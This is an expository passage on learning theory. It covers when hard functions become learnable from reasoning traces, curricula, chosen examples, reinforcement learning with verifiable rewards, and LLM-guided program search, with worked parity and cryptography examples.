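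The proof uses the decryption function of a lattice-based cryptosystem by Regev. Decryption means determining whether a number lies in one of the intervals that represent 0 or one of those that represent 1. The first thinker checks, for each interval that represents 0, whether the number lies outside it, and answers 1 if every check succeeds. The second checks, for each interval that represents 1, whether the number lies inside it, and answers 1 if any check succeeds.

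The first thinker's checks are all ones whenever the answer is 1, and the second thinker's checks are all zeros whenever it is 0. If the first thinker writes the traces for inputs whose answer is 1 and the second writes the others, every trace is correct, but the learner could have worked out its contents from the answer alone. The informative traces would be the first thinker's on inputs with answer 0 and the second's on inputs with answer 1, and the learner never sees them.

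The learner can still imitate each thinker separately and produce two candidate traces for a new input. One of them will almost certainly be right, but the learner has no efficient way to tell which. If it could learn to predict which thinker would have written the trace, it could choose the right one.

In the second theorem, the thinker behind each trace is still chosen at random, regardless of the input, but the examples are no longer labeled with the thinker. Learning is again infeasible once the number of thinkers grows slightly faster than log d. Under a different cryptographic assumption, any growth is enough, however slow. Joshi, Magen and colleagues conjecture that learning is infeasible even with two thinkers. The remedy is to pick out one thinker's traces and learn from those alone. With k thinkers, this requires collecting only about k times as many examples as with one.

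A learner does better still if it can choose which examples to get traces for. In the third theorem, it starts with a large set of questions and answers and requests traces in batches. One thinker writes all the traces in a batch, but an adversary may choose a different thinker for each batch. The learner can reach any desired accuracy in polynomial time by concentrating on the examples it still gets wrong and combining the rules it learns from all the batches. Higher accuracy requires more questions with answers and a few more batches, but not more traces per batch.

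Much of this hardness may not carry over to language models. The proofs let an adversary match inputs to thinkers so that the traces are uninformative, while people who write up solutions aren't trying to make them uninformative. Joshi, Magen and colleagues acknowledge that models benefit in practice from collections that mix traces from different thinkers, and that hardness results for arbitrary distributions often fail to reflect practical difficulty. Their theorems still suggest a reason why developers filter traces for a uniform style as well as for correct answers. They also imply that correct traces in the training data do not by themselves remove the hardness.

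### Traces of a secret rule

Traces of the functions that cryptographers design can reveal the secret key. AES with a 128-bit key first XORs the message block with the key. Anyone who sees the message and the result of this step can XOR the two to obtain the key, so one traced example is enough. In Kearns and Valiant's RSA construction, a trace would show which entries in the list of squares the holder of the secret multiplies, and the positions of those entries reveal the secret exponent.

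Learning from intermediate steps doesn't contradict the hardness theorems, which assume that the learner doesn't see those steps. The sealed box in the proof supplies only the function's values, and if the function is truly random, there are no intermediate steps to supply. A learner that needs them therefore can't be used to break the cipher.

This information is available only if someone with the key supplies it. A bank that encrypts its messages doesn't publish the intermediate states of its cipher, so when keys are secret, premise 2 normally holds along with premise 1. The exceptions are usually accidents. For example, a chip's power consumption depends on the values it is processing, so recordings of it contain noisy information about the intermediate states. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* reports that neural networks have extracted AES keys from 570 such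 recordings of an unprotected device, where classical analysis needs thousands or millions. With some protected devices, a single recording was enough.

Incomplete traces can also be dangerous. Speck32/64 has 22 rounds, and practical attacks exist for versions with up to about half that number. If a trace showed the state after every five rounds, an attacker would have to break at most five rounds at a time. If it showed only the state after round 11, the attacker would face two halves of 11 rounds each, which is close to the limit of practical attacks. In general, it is an open question how many steps a trace can omit before learning becomes hard again.

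### Methods that nobody knows

A trace records the steps of a method, so whoever or whatever writes it must already have the method. People can write out how to factor a number by trial division, or by the number field sieve, the fastest published method for ordinary computers. A model trained on these traces would learn to factor as slowly as those methods do. Nobody has published a fast method for ordinary computers, so there are no traces of one to train on. Developers often use a stronger model to write the traces, but that model must have acquired the method in some other way, perhaps by search.

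One might try to get around this by running a computation forwards and recording it backwards. For example, a program could hash a random message with SHA-256, save all the intermediate states, and reverse their order, so that the record leads from the hash to the message. The program can generate as many of these records as needed with little computation per record, and every one is correct.

If a model learned to predict each step of these reversed traces from the steps before it, it could work back from a new hash to a message in a few thousand steps, and so invert SHA-256 efficiently. So if SHA-256 is one-way, no amount of training on reversed traces can make every step predictable. The model has to guess from the first step, because undoing the last of the 64 rounds requires a 32-bit word that the hash function derived from the message. A wrong guess will almost certainly lead back to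 a state other than the one SHA-256 starts from.

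## Curricula and chosen training examples

Premise 3 in the argument from theorem to capability is that the choice of training inputs does not depend on the secret key. Developers of large models usually filter and reweight their data, and sometimes they use a curriculum, which is a choice or ordering of training examples, usually from easy to hard. A teacher who knows the secret key can pick examples that reveal it, and a developer who doesn't know it may still find inputs that make it easier to detect. By practicing on easier problems of the same kind, a model may also learn a method that works on the harder ones.

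### Parity with biased inputs

Gradient descent has trouble with parity because the usual inputs are uniform. In one parity problem, the input has 100 bits, each written as +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of ten secret bits. If each bit is independently +1 with probability 95 per cent, its mean is 0.9. The correlation of a bit with the answer is the average of their product. If the bit is secret, it occurs twice in that product and cancels out, which leaves nine bits and an average of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. If it isn't secret, the product has eleven different bits and an average of 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. On uniform inputs, each bit has a mean of 0, so both correlations are 0.

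From 10,000 examples, a learner can estimate each of these correlations with a typical error of about 0.01. If it classifies every position with an estimated correlation above 0.35 as secret, the chance that it misclassifies at least one of the 100 positions is about 0.5%. By comparison, gradient descent on uniform inputs needs about ten trillion examples.

For k secret positions and mean μ, the gap between the two correlations is μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1). It is largest when μ² = (k−1)/(k+1), a mean of about 0.905 for ten positions and 0.98 for fifty. With fifty secret positions the gap is only 0.015, but about 250,000 examples are enough to detect it. To choose a good mean, a developer needs to know roughly how many positions are secret, but not which ones, so premise 3 still holds.

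A program designed for parity targets has now solved the problem, but an ordinary network must still learn to compute the parity on uniform inputs. These have about fifty bits equal to −1, while the biased inputs have about five, so the network has trained on almost no inputs like them.

In *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) proved that a two-layer network can learn parities in polynomial time if it trains first on biased inputs and then on uniform ones. Without a curriculum, the running time of gradient methods with limited precision is n raised to a power that grows with k, where n is the number of input bits and k is the number of bits in the parity. The theorem for a standard loss function gives a running time of about n¹⁹, which at n = 100 would be long enough to try every possible parity. With a loss function chosen to suit the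 proof, the running time falls to about n³k⁸. For realistic sizes, their experiments are more informative than these bounds.

In one of these, a network with 100 hidden units had to learn a parity on 20 of 100 bits. With a mean of 0.95 in the first phase, it succeeded after 16,000 epochs. Its error on uniform inputs stayed at one half throughout the first phase and fell quickly to zero in the second, so testing only on uniform inputs would have shown no progress until then. The same network trained only on uniform inputs was still at chance after 25,000 epochs.

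Cornacchia and Mossel also found functions for which this kind of curriculum fails. A "Hamming mixture" is the parity of one secret set when an input has few +1 bits and the parity of a different set when it has more. A first phase on inputs with few +1 bits teaches the network nothing about the second set. For any curriculum with a fixed number of phases, some Hamming mixture remains infeasible for gradient descent with limited precision. They conjecture that a gradual shift from biased to uniform inputs would work.

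### Order and overall distribution

These experiments changed both the inputs and their order. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) isolated the effect of order by using the same dataset for training with and without a curriculum. Most of the inputs were uniform, and a small fraction were sparse, with few bits equal to −1. The curriculum presented the sparse inputs first. A developer can find these by counting the −1s in each input, without knowing the secret, and doing so for ten million inputs of 100 bits took less than a second.

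If the sparse fraction is below about n⁻⁴, a network trained with the curriculum provably learns in roughly n steps, while a network of similar size trained without it needs at least about n² steps. In shuffled data, the many uniform inputs drown out the signal from the few sparse ones. This condition is extreme, since at n = 100 fewer than about one input in a hundred million would be sparse. The lower bound also assumes some added noise in the gradients, and nobody has proved one for ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

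In experiments with five secret positions among 100, the curriculum saved the most data when 1 per cent of the inputs were sparse, and it slowed training when half were. For functions that add several parities, it mostly helped the model learn the parity with the fewest positions, and in one case it hardly helped.

In *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026) argue that the overall distribution of training examples matters more than their order. In their framework, the learner trains on correctly or noisily labelled inputs from one distribution, D′, but must do well on inputs from another, D. A shift between the two is positive when it makes learning easier, although researchers usually treat such shifts as a problem. Medvedev and colleagues hold that the main benefit of a positive shift is often to reduce computation.

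They apply this to noisy parity. Half of the training inputs are drawn uniformly at random, and in the other half each bit is −1 with probability 1/n. An efficient algorithm can learn any parity from on the order of n² log n such examples, even if each label is wrong with some fixed probability below one half. The learned parity then predicts well on every distribution of test inputs. Since the training input distribution D′ is the same for all parities, the inputs alone contain no information about which parity is being learned.

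The biased half is useful because many of its inputs isolate a single position. With n = 100, about 37 per cent of the biased inputs have exactly one bit equal to −1. The correct answer for such an input is −1 if that position is secret and +1 if it isn't. Ten thousand biased examples therefore include about 37 such inputs for each position, and taking the majority label for each position corrects for the wrong labels.

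This result is stronger than removing hardness specific to gradient methods, because researchers believe that no efficient algorithm of any kind can learn noisy parity from uniform inputs. The theorem is compatible with that belief because it assumes a different input distribution. Medvedev and colleagues also report that standard gradient descent on a two-layer network learned noisy parities from shifted inputs, including parities with many secret positions.

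### A teacher who knows the secret

If D′ may depend on the target function, it can encode that function. Medvedev and colleagues show that a learner can extract b bits of information from a suitably chosen distribution using a number of examples proportional to b. A learner can therefore learn any function that a small circuit computes, including pseudorandom functions, because the distribution can encode the circuit. They also prove this for gradient descent, but only on a specially built network that ignores the labels and decodes the inputs. They call this a form of "cheating" and leave open whether a standard network could learn every such function from well-chosen inputs.

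*Being Taught can be Faster than Asking Questions* (Rivest and Yin, 1995) studies teaching without such codes. In its model, a learner sees inputs one at a time, predicts each label and is then told the correct one, aiming to make few mistakes. A self-directed learner chooses the inputs itself, while a taught learner receives them from a teacher who knows the target function. The teacher's examples must work for every efficient learner that is consistent, meaning that its predictions always agree with some function in the family that fits all the examples so far. The teacher must therefore show enough examples to rule out every other function in the family, and a private code does not help.

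Under this rule, teaching often looks worse than self-study. For example, if the target function outputs 1 on at most one input, a self-directed learner can always predict 0 and make at most one mistake. But to teach the function that is 0 everywhere, the teacher has to show every input, because a consistent learner could otherwise predict 1 on an input it hasn't seen. In all the families of functions that researchers had previously studied, the self-directed learner made fewer mistakes.

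Rivest and Yin built a family for which the opposite is true. They start with a pseudorandom function whose key s has n bits and keep only the last bit of each output. If the inputs are listed in numerical order, these bits form a sequence of 2ⁿ zeros and ones. They then change this sequence in two steps:

1. Wherever n or more ones stand in a row, change some of them to zeros, so that no run of n ones remains.
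2. Write n ones at the inputs s, s + 1, …, s + n − 1, with a zero on either side.

The sequence now has exactly one run of n ones, and it starts at the key. With n = 4 and key 6, for example, the inputs 6, 7, 8 and 9 have the label 1, and 5 and 10 have the label 0. The teacher shows the n inputs in the run. No other function in the family has the value 1 on all of these inputs, so they identify the key. A consistent learner therefore makes at most n mistakes, all of them on these examples.

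A self-directed learner has to find the run among 2ⁿ inputs. With a 128-bit key, a trillion guesses would have less than a 10⁻²³ chance of hitting it. Outside the run, the function looks random, so the learner is wrong about half the time. Rivest and Yin prove that if one-way functions exist, the number of mistakes exceeds every polynomial in n for infinitely many n.

The order of the examples can also make learning harder. In *Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain*, Blum uses one-way functions to construct a very long sequence of inputs in which each input makes it easy to compute all later ones and their labels, but none of the earlier ones. A learner that has seen 999 random examples can use the one earliest in the sequence to predict the labels of about 99.9 per cent of new inputs. But if an adversary presents the sequence in reverse order,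 each new input is earlier in the sequence than all those the learner has seen, and the learner is wrong nearly half the time. Asking about inputs of its own choice doesn't help, because it can't compute the earlier inputs it would need to ask about.

All these teachers must have the key or know the target function. Developers know the function for a task such as addition and can choose examples that make it easier to learn, but that function isn't secret. Someone who has the key to a cipher in use has strong reasons not to provide such examples.

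### Hints that the training gradually removes

Training data with written-out steps is another way to pass on a secret. A model trained on such data may still need to write out the steps each time it answers. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) study how to remove this need in *Learning through Internalization*. They use "internalization" to mean that a network changes its weights so that it can carry out a procedure in far fewer steps than it first needed.

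The theorem again concerns parity. The trace gives the parity of the first secret bit, then of the first two, and so on up to all k. In the first phase, the network trains on complete traces. The second phase removes the trace's first entry, so the network has to compute the parity of the first two secret bits directly from the input. It can already predict the first secret bit, so it only has to find one more position. Each later phase removes another entry and adds another position. After k phases, the network computes the whole parity in a single pass, correctly on all 2ⁿ inputs, and the total time is polynomial.

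The network in the proof is a much simplified transformer with a fixed component that outputs 0 for even sums and 1 for odd ones, so training only has to find which positions to add up. In an experiment, Tsilivis and colleagues used an ordinary network without such a component. The secret consisted of 12 of the 25 input positions, and 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. Each input came with 11 hints, which were the parities of the first secret bit, the first two, and so on up to the first 11. The curriculum replaced the hints with random noise one after another. The network learned to answer without any hints, while one trained without hints from the start failed.

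Here too, the order turned out not to matter. A network that trained on a random mixture of all the stages also succeeded, as Medvedev and colleagues would expect. (There are only about 5.2 million ways to choose 12 positions out of 25, so a laptop could have tried them all. The experiment is about what gradient descent can find.)

Internalization was less reliable on other tasks. Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers to add up to 25 numbers modulo n. Training worked on full traces but failed on final answers alone. When the traces became gradually shorter, many networks learned to answer in a single pass, but these networks often failed on inputs that contained more large numbers than the training data. Networks were also less likely to succeed if n was prime. A network that has internalized a procedure may have found a shortcut that works only on familiar inputs.

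The hints are partial parities of the secret set, so nobody can produce them without knowing the secret. The experiment violates premises 2 and 3.

### Practice on easier problems

Training on easier problems from the same family can help a model even when those problems contain no information about the target problem's secret. For example, training on smaller moduli helped transformers learn to predict random-number generators.

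Practice on easy problems can help with hard ones only if some method works on both. A network could learn exhaustive search from ciphers with short keys, but each additional key bit doubles the work. It could also learn statistical patterns in the output of ciphers with fewer rounds, but these patterns fade with each added round, as they do in Speck.

Practice can therefore overcome a failure of training when an efficient method exists. Whether one exists for a full-strength cipher depends on the cipher, and the cryptographic assumption is that none does.

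### Families that resist every choice of inputs

The sealed-box argument for pseudorandom functions holds even when the learner chooses its own inputs, so it also rules out learning them from any efficient curriculum designed without the key. A codebreaker could design the same curriculum and get the labels from the box.

The argument covers curricula that respond to the model's mistakes, since the codebreaker can observe the mistakes too. It also covers practice on easier members of the family, because anyone can make up short keys and generate examples with them. The trick with biased bits fails here because the labels look like independent coin tosses whichever inputs the developer picks.

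Noisy parity is different because its presumed hardness depends on the learner not choosing the inputs. A learner that can make membership queries, which ask for the labels of chosen inputs, can ask about the inputs with a single −1 bit, one for each position. The biased distribution of Medvedev and colleagues produces many of these inputs by chance. So we have to know whether a hardness theorem allows membership queries before we conclude from it that no curriculum will help.

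Kearns and Valiant's theorem does not cover learners that choose their own training examples. The eavesdropper in the proof can only label messages that she has encrypted herself. If the learner asks for the label of any other encrypted message, she can't answer, because she would have to decrypt it first. With RSA, an attacker who got answers to about a thousand such questions could recover a thousand-bit message. For example, with N = 55 and e = 3, the message 7 encrypts to 13. Multiplying 13 by 2³ gives 49 mod 55, which is the encryption of 14. The last bit of 14 is 0, which reveals that the original message is below 55/2, since doubling a larger message would have passed 55 and left an odd remainder.

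In 1991, Angluin and Kharitonov proved that Boolean formulae remain hard to learn even with membership queries, under the same assumptions about RSA, factoring and quadratic residues that Kearns and Valiant had used. Their proof replaces the earlier cipher with one that stays secure even if the eavesdropper has already obtained decryptions of encrypted messages of her choice.

They also proved a result about formulae in disjunctive normal form, which have the shape "all of these conditions hold, or all of those do, or …". If there are one-way functions that small circuits cannot invert, these formulae are either learnable without queries or unlearnable even with them. The proof works by attaching a digital signature to each example and making the function uninformative on inputs without a valid signature. A learner can't forge signatures, so it learns nothing from querying inputs it makes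 up itself.

By contrast, Blum notes that finite automata become efficiently learnable when the learner can make membership queries as well as see examples. Kearns and Valiant had shown that they are hard to learn from examples alone. The table compares the four families under the relevant cryptographic assumptions.

| Family | Learnable from examples the learner didn't choose? | Learnable with membership queries? |
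|---|---|---|
| Noisy parity | Believed not, on uniform inputs | Yes |
| Finite automata | Not on every distribution | Yes |
| Boolean formulae | Not on every distribution | Not on every distribution |
| Pseudorandom functions | No, even on uniform inputs | No |

A "yes" in the last column doesn't guarantee that a fixed curriculum will work. The algorithm for automata chooses each question based on earlier answers, which isn't possible with a dataset prepared in advance. But a "no" for membership queries rules out every efficient curriculum designed without the key, because the learner could have requested all of the curriculum's examples itself.

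### When more data can replace computation

Developers can also save computation by collecting more examples. In noiseless parity, if the secret is a set of ten positions among 100, sixty random examples almost certainly determine it. But Gaussian elimination on those examples leaves about a trillion sets that fit, and the learner has to search for the one with exactly ten positions. With 110 examples, elimination gives the answer without a search.

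In 1997, Decatur, Goldreich and Ron defined the computational sample complexity of a family of functions as the number of examples an efficient learner needs. Under cryptographic assumptions, they constructed families for which this number exceeds what a learner with unlimited time would need by any chosen polynomial factor. An efficient learner can still learn these families if it has enough examples.

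Such a gap can arise with a pseudorandom function that has a 128-bit key and is changed on one input in 10,000. On these inputs, which anyone can recognise, the label is one of the key's bits, and the input shows which one. As before, about 9,300 examples determine a good answer, but they directly reveal only about one bit of the key, and searching for the rest is infeasible. A million and a half examples reveal about 88 bits, and a computer testing a billion keys per second could find the other 40 in under twenty minutes. About seven million examples typically reveal the whole key.

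In this family, a developer who doesn't know the key could do far better by choosing the inputs. About 700 training inputs are enough if all of them are of the kind that reveals a key bit. *Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) finds that changing the proportions of a training mixture can often improve test performance, even if its components are unrelated and learning one doesn't help with another.

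In both cases, the additional examples contain information that is easier to use than what the learner already had. More examples of a pseudorandom function without such a leak don't help, because they contain no such information.

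## Finding the steps by search and reward

Someone has to supply the traces, hints and well-chosen examples that can make hard rules learnable, but a system may also be able to find the intermediate steps itself. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics and code, the score (the reward) often depends only on whether the final answer is correct. People therefore supply no more than they do in end-to-end supervision, but the model writes out intermediate steps, and the steps that led to correct answers become training data.

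Premise 2, that the training data show only inputs and final answers, can therefore fail even if nobody writes out the intermediate steps. Whether it fails depends on how often the model's own attempts succeed.

### The arithmetic of coverage

Coverage is the probability that a model's own samples already contain a correct solution. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts include at least one success with probability

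1 − (1 − p)^k.

The average of this over a set of problems is called pass@k.

Suppose a solution requires 50 choices between two options, only one sequence leads to the right answer, and the model chooses at random. Then p is 2⁻⁵⁰, so about one sample in 10¹⁵ earns a reward. At a million samples per second, the first success would take 36 years on average. Until then, every attempt scores zero and training has nothing to reinforce. GRPO, a widely used training method, compares attempts at the same problem with each other, so a group of 16 failures gives no indication of what to change.

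Coverage rises steeply if the model is better than random at each choice. One attempt in 1.8 million succeeds at 75 per cent accuracy per choice, one in 194 at 90 per cent, and more than half at 99 per cent. Feedback on each choice helps even more. If a checker could judge each choice separately, 50 checks would be enough, because rejecting one option leaves only the other.

If the choices are the bits of a secret key, guessing them is exhaustive search, and a random guess at a 128-bit key is right with probability about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Reinforcement learning could in principle do better than guessing. But the sealed-box argument rules this out for pseudorandom functions if the rewards depend only on labelled examples, because a codebreaker could run the whole loop of sampling, scoring and training.

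### Rare traces among many short answers

Coverage is much better if the model has seen a few solutions. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, assume that web text contains correct worked solutions even for difficult tasks, but only rarely. They imitate this with a task where the input is a string of d bits and the answer is the parity of all of them, so there is no secret set. A share p of the training sequences include the running parity after each bit, and the rest give only the answer.

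Tsilivis and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to predict the next token in these sequences. When d = 50 and a quarter of the sequences contained traces, the networks' most likely answers were no better than guesses, even after training on about 13 million sequences. When three quarters contained traces, the networks soon answered perfectly. The threshold between these two outcomes was about one third.

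The threshold follows from the first two tokens. With bits written as +1 and −1, every trace starts with the first input bit, x₁. A short answer is the parity of the whole input, which the network can't predict in one step and which equals x₁ half the time. So a share p of all sequences starts with x₁ and continues, while a share (1 − p)/2 starts with x₁ and stops. After x₁, continuing is more likely than stopping only if p > (1 − p)/2, which means p > 1/3. Below that, a network that always picks the most probable token writes x₁ and stops, so it gives the first bit as the parity of all fifty.

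Such a network has nevertheless learned to write traces. If it samples tokens according to their probabilities, it writes a complete, correct trace with probability p and otherwise guesses. At p = 1/4 it is right 62.5 per cent of the time, and a majority vote over 101 samples would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

Reinforcement learning exploits the same difference. In its simplest form, the developer keeps the correct samples and trains on those. Nearly all the traces are correct but only half of the guesses are, so the share of traces rises from p to

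p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p).

This doubles the odds p/(1 − p) in every round. A share of one quarter becomes two fifths after one round, which is above the threshold. Passing the threshold takes nine rounds when starting from one trace in a thousand, and nineteen from one in a million. In the experiments, accuracy rose from chance to 100 per cent almost immediately, while the typical response grew from one token to fifty.

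Tsilivis and colleagues prove that next-token training followed by reinforcement learning learns parity in polynomial time, provided that the share of traces in the training data is not exponentially small in d. The proof uses a simplified model made of linear predictors and a reward that checks the whole trace. In most of their experiments with transformers, rewarding only the final answer was enough.

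The method fails if the network hasn't learned from the traces before reinforcement learning starts. When the task was multiplying two five-digit numbers and a quarter of the data included traces, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 per cent. With seven-digit numbers and traces in a tenth of the data, none of three networks learned to use the traces, and reinforcement learning could not help.

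In these experiments the steps came from the training data, and reinforcement learning only made the model use them. This still matters for premise 2, because rare traces can be enough. About 14 traced examples reveal a secret set among 100 positions, so if one example in a thousand has a trace, about 14,000 examples contain enough traces to identify the set.

### Rewards without any traces

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task for which the model never sees a trace. The prompt lists, in any order, the links of two separate chains of n points each, followed by a starting point. The model must name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. It can write down other points first, and it gets a reward only if its final answer is correct. Following the links one by one solves the task. Under standard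 assumptions, no transformer of fixed depth can solve it for all n in a single step.

The theorems concern a one-layer transformer that starts with a slight bias towards moving forwards along a link and sometimes jumps to the other chain. If a fixed share of the training problems start within a constant number of steps of the end, training on final answers teaches the model to follow the links in time proportional to n². The trained model also solves problems that start much further from the end. The proof adds a condition that excludes problems of medium difficulty, but the experiments suggest that this condition is unnecessary. If every training problem requires at least a fixed fraction of n steps, the model's behaviour barely changes even after a training time exponential in n.

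Rewards are common in this task, because a model that wanders at random reaches the correct end half the time, but on long problems they contain almost no information. Suppose that at each step the model has a one in ten chance of jumping instead of moving forwards, and that after a jump it is equally likely to finish at either end. If the end is two steps away, it avoids a jump 81 per cent of the time and is right about 90 per cent of the time. If the end is 100 steps away, it avoids a jump only once in 38,000 attempts and is right 50.001 per cent of the time. At that distance, a model slightly better at following links would earn practically the same reward, so training can't detect the improvement.

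Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters, to solve systems of equations in which each variable depends on others. The reward again depended on the final answer (and on following the required format). They tested all the models on problems of complexity 15.

| Complexity of training problems | Accuracy at complexity 15 |
|---|---|
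| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15, mixed | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10, mixed | 91.6% |

The model in the last row was never trained on problems as hard as those in the test. Training only on very simple problems also failed, so the mixture has to include some fairly hard ones.

Reinforcement learning can thus find a procedure that nobody has demonstrated, but it needs problems on which a partly learned version of the procedure earns more reward than chance. A pseudorandom function provides no such problems. Without the key, all inputs are equally hard, and a key with most of its bits correct may predict the labels no better than random guessing.

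### Why exploration depends on the base model

A better search strategy might make up for poor coverage. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, asked how far this can go. Let π_ref(y|x) be the probability that the base model, the one from which reinforcement learning starts, gives response y to prompt x. Let π*(y|x) be the same probability for the best model that training could reach, given a penalty for moving too far from the base model. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

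C = max π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), over all x and y.

C is roughly the number of samples from the base model needed to see a good response. If the best model almost always gets 50 binary choices all right and the base model chooses at random, C is about 2⁵⁰.

Foster and colleagues distinguish the number of responses that need scoring from the number that the learner has to sample. Scoring may require a human expert or a slow proof checker. A learner can keep the number of scores small, even if coverage is poor, by asking for them only where they would be informative. But every learner in their framework has to sample at least on the order of C responses, unless the penalty for departing from the base model lowers that minimum.

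In the example behind this theorem, only one response earns a high reward, and the base model rarely produces it. The learner can sample from the base model until that response appears, or it can search for parameter settings that make it likely. But the search has exponentially many directions to try, and nearly all of them make no noticeable difference. Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm whose computation grows only polynomially in C and the other quantities, so coverage is sufficient as well as necessary in this framework.

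The result applies to models that reweight the base model's responses using a fixed set of features, and to learners that can find responses only by sampling. It does not apply to a system that constructs responses another way, such as by running a solver.

Under a further assumption, the work required depends on coverage at each token instead of over the whole response. In the example with 50 choices, the ratio for one choice is only 2. The assumption is roughly that known features indicate how promising an unfinished response is. This is plausible for many proofs and programs, because a skilled reader can recognise progress in them. It fails for a secret parity, because a nearly correct guess is useless.

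### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) summarises the two main positions on whether this training lets language models solve problems they couldn't solve before. In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that trained models are more often right on the first attempt, but that base models overtake them when both get many attempts. They concluded that training only changes how likely a model is to produce solutions that the base model could already produce. Liu and colleagues argued that longer training does extend the range of problems a model can solve.

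*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training can strengthen, keep or lose the correct solutions already in the model's distribution, but cannot add new ones unless something outside the model supplies them.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) presents evidence against this view. Some problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, including problems from a benchmark not used in training, although the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others. The study concludes that the model gained abilities that the base model lacked entirely. But 256 failures don't rule out that the base model could already solve these problems occasionally. A model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts will still fail 256 times in a row about 8 per cent of the time, and one that solves it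 in 0.1 per cent of attempts will do so 77 per cent of the time.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both patterns in the same trained model. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems. On most benchmarks, especially in mathematics, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell. On BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solves, the trained Qwen model's pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and its pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. The overall BoxNet scores therefore show no sign of the loss in pass@k that *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* argues accompanies every gain in pass@1.

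Cheng and colleagues also collected 16 responses from each Qwen model to each of 240 questions and compared the strategies used. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, an average of 2.66 against the base model's 3.24. Yet 12.7 per cent of its responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 base responses compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search. Again, a strategy that the base model uses 4 per cent of the time would be missing from 16 responses more often than not.

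In the theory that Cheng and colleagues propose, training changes only how often the model chooses each of its existing strategies. This is enough to explain gains and losses in coverage. Suppose the only strategy that solves a problem has a probability of 1 in 5,000. Then 1,024 attempts include it 19 per cent of the time. If training on other problems makes the strategy ten times as likely, the figure rises to 87 per cent. If training makes a strategy ten times less likely, the figure can fall from 87 to 19 per cent, while easier problems in the same benchmark improve. (Their experiments ran for only 200 training steps, so they are not a strong test of Liu and colleagues' claim about long training.)

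Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the individual tokens that account for the gains from reinforcement learning. On 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, reinforcement learning raised a four-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's top choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4 per cent of positions, recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35 per cent alone.

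The base model could therefore do almost all of the work once another model had made a few decisions for it, but it did not reliably make those decisions itself. Zhang and colleagues tried to concentrate the base model's samples on the responses to which it already assigned the highest probability, but this did not consistently improve its results on AIME. Combining the two models also preserved more variety than using the trained model alone. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5 per cent of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4 per cent.

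Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so in the strictest sense training can only change those probabilities. By this standard, raising the probability of a proof from 10⁻¹⁵ to one half would not create an ability, even though nobody could in practice have obtained the proof by sampling from the base model. For a forecast, it matters more whether training can raise the probability that far. Ran-Milo and colleagues' results suggest that it sometimes can, because practice on easier problems improves coverage on harder ones. So reinforcement learning may still succeed on a problem that the base model failed in a thousand attempts, but only if there is some route from easier problems to the hard one on which rewards are informative.

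### Learning by writing programs

A language model can also search for the rule itself and write it down as a program. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, tested this on 13 yes-or-no tasks. ERM stands for empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the rule that makes the fewest errors on the data. The classical way to do this for programs is to try all of them in order of length, but with 128 possible characters there are already 10²¹ strings of length ten. Singhal and colleagues let a language model propose the candidates:

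1. Collect 200 labelled examples and set half of them aside.
2. Give the other half to the language model and ask it for a Python program that computes the labels. Do this up to five times.
3. Run each program on the examples set aside, and discard any that don't work.
4. Keep the program with the fewest errors.

The model's parameters don't change, and it receives no feedback from step 3. A wrong program is unlikely to pass the test. For example, a program that errs on 10 per cent of inputs would get all 100 held-out examples right only about three times in 100,000.

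The tasks included computing parities over three or ten secret positions and recognizing palindromes, correctly nested brackets, and prime numbers. Singhal and colleagues also trained transformers by gradient descent for comparison. Some were trained on the same 200 examples, and one, with 75 million parameters, was trained on 100,000 examples per task. The table shows accuracy on new inputs of length 100. "With tools" means GPT-5-Thinking, the OpenAI model that proposed the programs, could run code while working on its proposals.

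| Task | Program search with tools, 200 examples | Program search without tools, 200 examples | Gradient descent, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of ten secret positions | 100% | 50.4% | 50.7% |
| Parity after running a cellular automaton | 100% | 50.2% | 50.4% |
| Is the number prime? | 100% | 52.9% | about 60% |
| Is the number plus 47 prime? | 80.6% | 64.0% | not reported |
| Parity based on a SHA-256 hash | 50.1% | 50.2% | not reported |

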